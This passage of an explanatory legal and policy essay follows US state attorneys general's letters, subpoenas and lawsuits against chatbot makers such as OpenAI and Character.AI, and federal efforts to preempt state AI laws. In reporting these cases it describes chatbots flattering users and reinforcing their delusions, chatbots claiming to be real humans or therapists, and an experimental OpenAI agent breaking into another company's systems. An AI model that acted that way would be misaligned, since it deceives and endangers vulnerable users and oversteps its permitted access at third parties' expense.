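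California, Tennessee and North Carolina signed the November letter to Congress but not the December letter to the companies, so California's absence in December was hardly a concession to the federal government. West Virginia, which helped lead the December letter, had not signed the November one, and neither had Florida or Colorado. Evidently, an attorney general could want existing law enforced against chatbots without joining the campaign for new state AI laws.

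Congress did not pass the ban. The Senate had rejected a similar measure by 99 votes to 1 in July, and Republican lawmakers failed to get the new one into the defence bill.

### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress. On 8 December he announced an executive order, writing that "There must be only One Rulebook", and he signed it on 11 December. The attorneys general had sent their letter to the companies two days before he signed, although Inside Investigator presented it as a response to the order. The letter became public on 10 December. William Tong of Connecticut told the outlet that he expected his colleagues to keep defending the states' right to fill what he called an "inexcusable federal vacuum".

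The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The department did so on 9 January 2026. In its memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the US Attorney General repeated the argument about start-ups and listed the grounds for challenging a state law: it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations preempt it, or it is "otherwise unlawful".

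The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws, including any that the task force should challenge. It had not done so by 29 April, seven weeks after the deadline, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

States with laws on that list could also lose federal money. The Commerce Department was to make them ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the part of a federal programme for extending broadband to places without it that is not spent on building networks. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. In *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen expects states to challenge the broadband condition in court because the Constitution limits the conditions Washington can attach to grants.

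The order also addresses deception, which is the attorneys general's best legal ground. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". His example was Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. This theory would be hard to use against the letter's central complaint, since a chatbot that tells a paranoid man he is sane, or claims to be a real woman, isn't producing a truthful output. The letter's demands for public reporting are more vulnerable to challenge, because a state law requiring the incident logs or the reports on training data would be the kind of disclosure rule that the order singles out as a possible violation of the First Amendment.

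The order's exception for child safety, which many accounts mention, appears in the section that directs White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. It bars them from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state protections for children. It does not stop the task force from suing over a state child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. Sacks promised at the signing that the administration would not push back on children's safety, but the order does not require this.

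The order cannot cancel any state law. Federal law overrides state law when Congress passes a statute, or when an agency issues a valid regulation under powers Congress gave it, and the courts decide whether the two conflict. A president can direct federal officials to sue, but a state law remains in force until a judge blocks it or Congress displaces it. On the day Trump announced the order, Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, wrote that it "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action".

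General consumer protection law is harder to displace than a state AI statute. Federal officials can put a statute written specifically for AI on a list and ask a court to strike it down, but a ban on deceptive practices covers businesses of all kinds, from car dealers to chatbot makers. To stop attorneys general from using that ban against AI companies, Congress would have to justify letting those companies mislead customers when other businesses can't, and few members would want to defend that vote.

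A broad federal clause about AI models could still block a state consumer protection case about sycophancy, as a similar clause did for airlines. In 1978 Congress barred states from enforcing laws relating to airlines' rates, routes and services. The Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that this stopped attorneys general from using consumer protection law against misleading fare advertisements.

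### xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado

According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, the first federal challenge to a state AI law under the order concerned Colorado's AI Act of 2024, not chatbots that flatter people. The act required developers and users of systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home to take reasonable care against discrimination. xAI, which had received the December letter, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the act. The defendant was Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who had signed the letter.

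xAI argued that the law compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with an equal protection argument of its own. Because companies could be liable when a system's results differed between groups, it said, the law forced them to discriminate in order to even the results out. It also objected to an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity. The department claimed as well that the law "jeopardizes the United States' position as the global AI leader", as quoted by Mekelburg (2026), in *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*.

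No judge ruled on these arguments before the law changed. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that Weiser would not enforce the law or investigate violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. It focuses on transparency and consumers' rights when automated tools influence important decisions, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delayed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law may leave xAI with little or nothing to sue over.

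The federal government therefore got much of what it wanted without winning in court. Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, had told Bloomberg that the order was "designed to chill state-level action", and events in Colorado partly fit that description. But Polis and Weiser had both criticised the original law before the lawsuit, and legislators had already postponed it, so state officials were already somewhat open to changing it.

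In a case more relevant to the letter, xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, a requirement similar to part of demand 11. The trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI's appeal was pending in April. The Colorado arguments about discrimination would not help a company accused of letting its chatbot pose as human, but a ruling that training-data summaries are compelled speech would make several of the attorneys general's reporting demands hard to enact.

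### Congress in 2026

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 was milder than the order. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome but to leave states their traditional powers over fraud, consumer protection and child protection. That would leave most of the December letter's legal basis in place, depending on how Congress worded the statute. If the statute treated any investigation of a model's behaviour as AI regulation, it would largely defeat a promise to preserve consumer protection.

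Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would not affect laws on the use or deployment of models. The headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) therefore overstates the draft's scope.

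Meta's "Big sis Billie" told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real. The draft would not block an attorney general from suing over that statement, because the suit would apply a general law to a product already in use. A new state law requiring companies to test models for sycophancy before release, or to report changes in their training data, would probably count as regulating development. The draft would thus protect much of the attorneys general's power to sue over what chatbots do, but block states from enacting some of the safeguards in the letter.

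The draft's own safety rules would not replace those safeguards. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and cover "catastrophic" risks, which the draft defines as death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. Harm that a chatbot does to one user at a time might never reach that threshold. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards on transparency, audits and whistleblowers, according to a document from Trahan's office.

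Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor for state AI law into a federal ceiling. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. That same month the White House was negotiating a different deal with Congress, in which it would support measures such as the Kids Online Safety Act in return for preemption of some state AI laws.

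On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for the most advanced models, covering audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By September three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that went further. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators had not published the text, so it was unclear whether the override would cover consumer protection suits over chatbots.

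On 24 September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. Their concerns had shifted from flattering chatbots towards dangers to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. They wanted any federal law to leave state regulation alone and to give state attorneys general full authority to enforce it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Such a law would give companies a national standard but not the single rulebook they had lobbied for, since states could still add their own rules.

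Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard has become possible. A bill to create one would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto, so Democrats who want strict federal rules may have to offer him some preemption of state laws in exchange.

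## From letter to subpoena and lawsuits, January to December 2026

Kentucky attorney general Russell Coleman, who had signed the December letter, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana, in a Kentucky state court on 8 January 2026. The companies' replies to the letter were not due for another eight days. The suit was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by O'Melveny lawyers.

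### Kentucky and the Character.AI bankruptcy

Coleman's complaint has five counts under consumer protection, privacy and related laws. He alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and material on self-harm, and that it collected children's data without their parents' consent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), some of the chatbots imitated characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street, and others called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors. One girl allegedly said about 50 times that she intended to kill herself, and the company neither told her parents nor tried to connect her with help.

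The complaint overlaps most with the letter on chatbots that pose as human. Coleman alleges that the company failed to disclose that its characters could assure children they were real, and that some of them encouraged delusions. He is seeking a permanent injunction, the profits from the alleged conduct and $2,000 for each wilful violation. The total in penalties would depend on how a court counts violations.

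Character Technologies had announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats with its characters. A year later, attorneys general considered the restrictions incomplete and noted that nothing required the company or a future owner to keep them, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026).

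Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, which it blamed on high development costs, and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Two days later, 40 attorneys general notified the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to deal with child safety and the privacy of users' conversations. California, New York, Pennsylvania and Kentucky signed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The notice reserves the states' right to object later, but it is not a lawsuit or a formal objection. On 4 November the court approved the bidding rules, according to the Character.AI team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

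Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but generally not a state's action to enforce its consumer protection law. Coleman can probably still seek an injunction, though he would have to wait with other creditors to collect any penalty. A buyer may also be able to acquire the software without the company's liabilities, so the conditions of the sale could matter more to Character.AI's users than the outcome of Coleman's suit. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on his allegations by 7 December.

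### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

James Uthmeier of Florida, another signatory, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts. Four come under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, including one about data collected from children under 13. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

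Uthmeier treats sycophancy as a business strategy. He alleges that OpenAI makes money through ChatGPT "affirming whatever users tell it and drawing them deeper into delusions", because long conversations produce training data and sell subscriptions. His best example is Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school and came to believe, over weeks of conversation, that he had found a theory that broke modern cryptography. ChatGPT told him he would need the paid version to work the theory out, and he upgraded immediately. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it assured him it wasn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found from the logs that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

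The complaint also cites a Washington Post statistic that ChatGPT says "yes" around ten times as often as "no". This is less informative than the figures above, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions.

The complaint is weaker where it relies on OpenAI's own admissions. Uthmeier quotes the company's statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and lists Adam Raine among the model's users. But OpenAI was describing the faulty update of late April 2025, and Raine had died on 11 April. The earlier version he used may well have been sycophantic too, but the quotation isn't evidence of that. Uthmeier also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people, which OpenAI does not accept.

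Much of the complaint has little to do with flattery. Uthmeier alleges that before the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, ChatGPT told the gunman when the student union was busiest and how his handgun worked. He also objects to invented court cases and bad tax advice, and cites studies suggesting that heavy use weakens critical thinking. The attorneys general had used the term "delusional output" similarly broadly in their letter. Two of the letter's five cases, Raine's and Stein-Erik Soelberg's, also appear in the complaint.

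Neither the ten counts nor the passages on sycophancy cite the letter. This is a little surprising, because the letter would be useful evidence that violations were wilful, at least those after December 2025. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

Besides penalties, Uthmeier wants damages, restitution and OpenAI's profits from the alleged conduct. He also wants Altman held personally liable, alleging that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time to test GPT-4o. He has asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. These demands go far beyond the letter's requests for age-appropriate conversations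 and outside testing.

OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police over two shootings in Florida (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). By July, Uthmeier's case was in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon, and he was trying to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). His complaint disclaims any federal claim, which helps to keep a case in state court. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*) without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law.

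### The June subpoena

New York served a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June, reportedly on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general and with questions that explicitly mentioned sycophancy. The December letter also came from 42 attorneys general, but the groups were not identical, since California, reported as a co-leader of the investigation, had not signed the letter. The Associated Press could confirm only that several states were involved. Condon reported that it had emailed a dozen attorneys general for details and none had replied.

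OpenAI said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would respond "constructively". It pointed to its age prediction and parental tools, and to safeguards that direct people in difficulty to outside help.

The subpoena may be the most important of these actions, even though it contains no accusation against OpenAI. In the letter, the attorneys general had asked companies to publish their safety tests and incident logs, and a subpoena can compel companies to hand over such records. Internal records could show whether OpenAI knew that a model was flattering vulnerable users, and whether anyone kept that behavior because it increased use. Families and outside researchers have had to guess at this from chat logs. The subpoena also came at an awkward time for OpenAI, which had filed preliminary papers for a stock market flotation days earlier and would have to tell investors about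 serious legal risks.

No findings from the investigation are publicly known.

### The eight suits of 14 October

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Apart from the references to violence, this is close to the December letter's argument. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents, a complaint that also appeared in the letter.

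The suits rest on state consumer protection laws, which typically allow a court to order changes to a company's practices and impose a penalty for each violation. The states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes a warning in Idaho's complaint of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Idaho will find that threat much harder to prove than misleading advertising.

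That warning refers to OpenAI's experimental agents, one of which had broken into another AI company's systems in July. On 3 August the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about the break-in. They asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to it until the company could show it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. Six of the 15 sued ten weeks later.

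The August 2026 letter is at least as plausible a forerunner of the October suits as the December 2025 letter. Five of the eight plaintiffs (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the December letter. Kansas and Nebraska signed only the August letter, and Arizona signed neither. No public source shows that the December letter caused any of the suits, though Bloomberg Government lists it among the steps that preceded Kentucky's suit.

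Of the four states that led the December letter, only West Virginia is among the October plaintiffs. Massachusetts and Pennsylvania joined the notice in the Character.AI bankruptcy that same day, and Massachusetts issued its own announcement, *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Pennsylvania's legislature had strengthened its attorney general's powers over harmful AI earlier in the year, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). All the October plaintiffs except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so the suits lack the party balance that gave the letter some of its weight.

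OpenAI responded that it had built protections for young users that many competitors lack, and that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It added that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The average obscures the few who spend hours a day on it, as Raine did.

A better point for OpenAI is that all the incidents in the suits may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it launched in August 2026. That could weaken the case for an injunction, though it would not excuse earlier violations. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended. In early December, the suits were less than two months old and no ruling on their merits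 had been reported.

The states recently succeeded against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. *Kentucky AG talks about safety reforms from Meta settlement* (Buczek, 2026) put the total at $17 billion and Kentucky's share at $358 million. The settlement shows that consumer protection suits over a product's design can become expensive enough to change the product, though it does not bind any court in a later case. The litigation, in which 42 attorneys general took part, began in 2023 and took almost three years to produce that result.

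Other officials are still writing letters. On 3 December 2026, 21 local prosecutors, including all five New York City district attorneys, asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies for safeguards against gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They too complained that chatbots mirror users and validate harmful impulses. Their proposals are more concrete than most of the 16 demands. For example, if a user mentions firearms and shows violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should enter a crisis mode that the user can't undo by calling the conversation role play.

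### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A private suit was the first test of the companies' main defences. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character Technologies in 2024, and several states, including Illinois, later began investigating the company. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims.

Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the words were speech. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also let a claim proceed under Florida's deceptive practices act, the statute Uthmeier now uses against OpenAI.

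Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her lawsuit in January 2026, the same week Kentucky filed its suit. The case ended before a jury heard the evidence or an appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

### Product, speech, Section 230 and cause

OpenAI is now asking another federal court in Florida to reject the product theory, in three private suits over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), supports part of this argument. Two mushroom pickers who had relied on an encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book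 are not a product, so the publisher was not liable under product liability law.

Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it applies fairly well to sycophancy. A tendency to agree with users about everything, from their medication to their theories of physics, is a property of the model that the developer can change, whereas the time when a student union is busiest is information, like an encyclopedia entry. Florida's complaint is vague about what a safer design would be, but OpenAI's April 2025 rollback is an obvious example. The sycophancy claims may therefore be better product claims than the ones about shootings, even though the shootings are more shocking.

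The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle for a state than for a bereaved parent, because the state is asking to restrict what a chatbot may tell people. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* indicates that OpenAI has raised free speech in the shooting suits too. Florida's request to keep minors off ChatGPT altogether faces the greatest risk. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and ChatGPT has many more educational uses than those games.

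Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for content supplied by others, looks like a weaker defence. It protects Facebook when a user posts a libel, but ChatGPT composes its own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it was not meant to cover such output. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. The company might have a partial argument, since users write the descriptions of many of its characters, and OpenAI might have one when ChatGPT repeats text from a website. Neither argument would help much with a flattering reply the model generated.

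Florida will probably have the most difficulty proving causation in its negligence and product counts. Uthmeier has to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the harm, even though in the shooting cases another person chose to commit a crime. In one of the private suits, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In cases of delusion and suicide, the company can point to illness that began before the user started using ChatGPT.

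### Why deception claims may be easier to win

A deception claim can avoid much of this if it concerns what the company told the public about its chatbot. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" when it knew otherwise. OpenAI wrote that statement, so Section 230 doesn't apply. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, and it makes no difference whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under Florida law, the state has to show that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment, but it doesn't have to prove that the statement led to anyone's death.

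The other consumer protection counts are less straightforward. Florida says that to show a practice is unfair, it must prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, which reopens some of the dispute about cause. Uthmeier also calls it deceptive for ChatGPT to say "I" and express emotion. The free speech defence is available again here because the claim is about the chatbot's output, and most adults also know that ChatGPT is software. The claim would be much stronger against a persona like Meta's "Big sis Billie".

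Even on the advertising claims, a court would probably find "Safety is core to our mission" too vague to call false, though it could check a promise about teenagers' safety against test results. OpenAI also has a standing notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Uthmeier complains that the advertisements leave it out.

The larger problem is the remedy for misleading advertising. A court can fine the company and order it to stop making the claim, but OpenAI could comply by rewriting its marketing and leaving the model as flattering as before. To make OpenAI change the model, the states would have to win on unfairness or defective design, where the defences are stronger, or use the threat of penalties to negotiate a settlement like Meta's.
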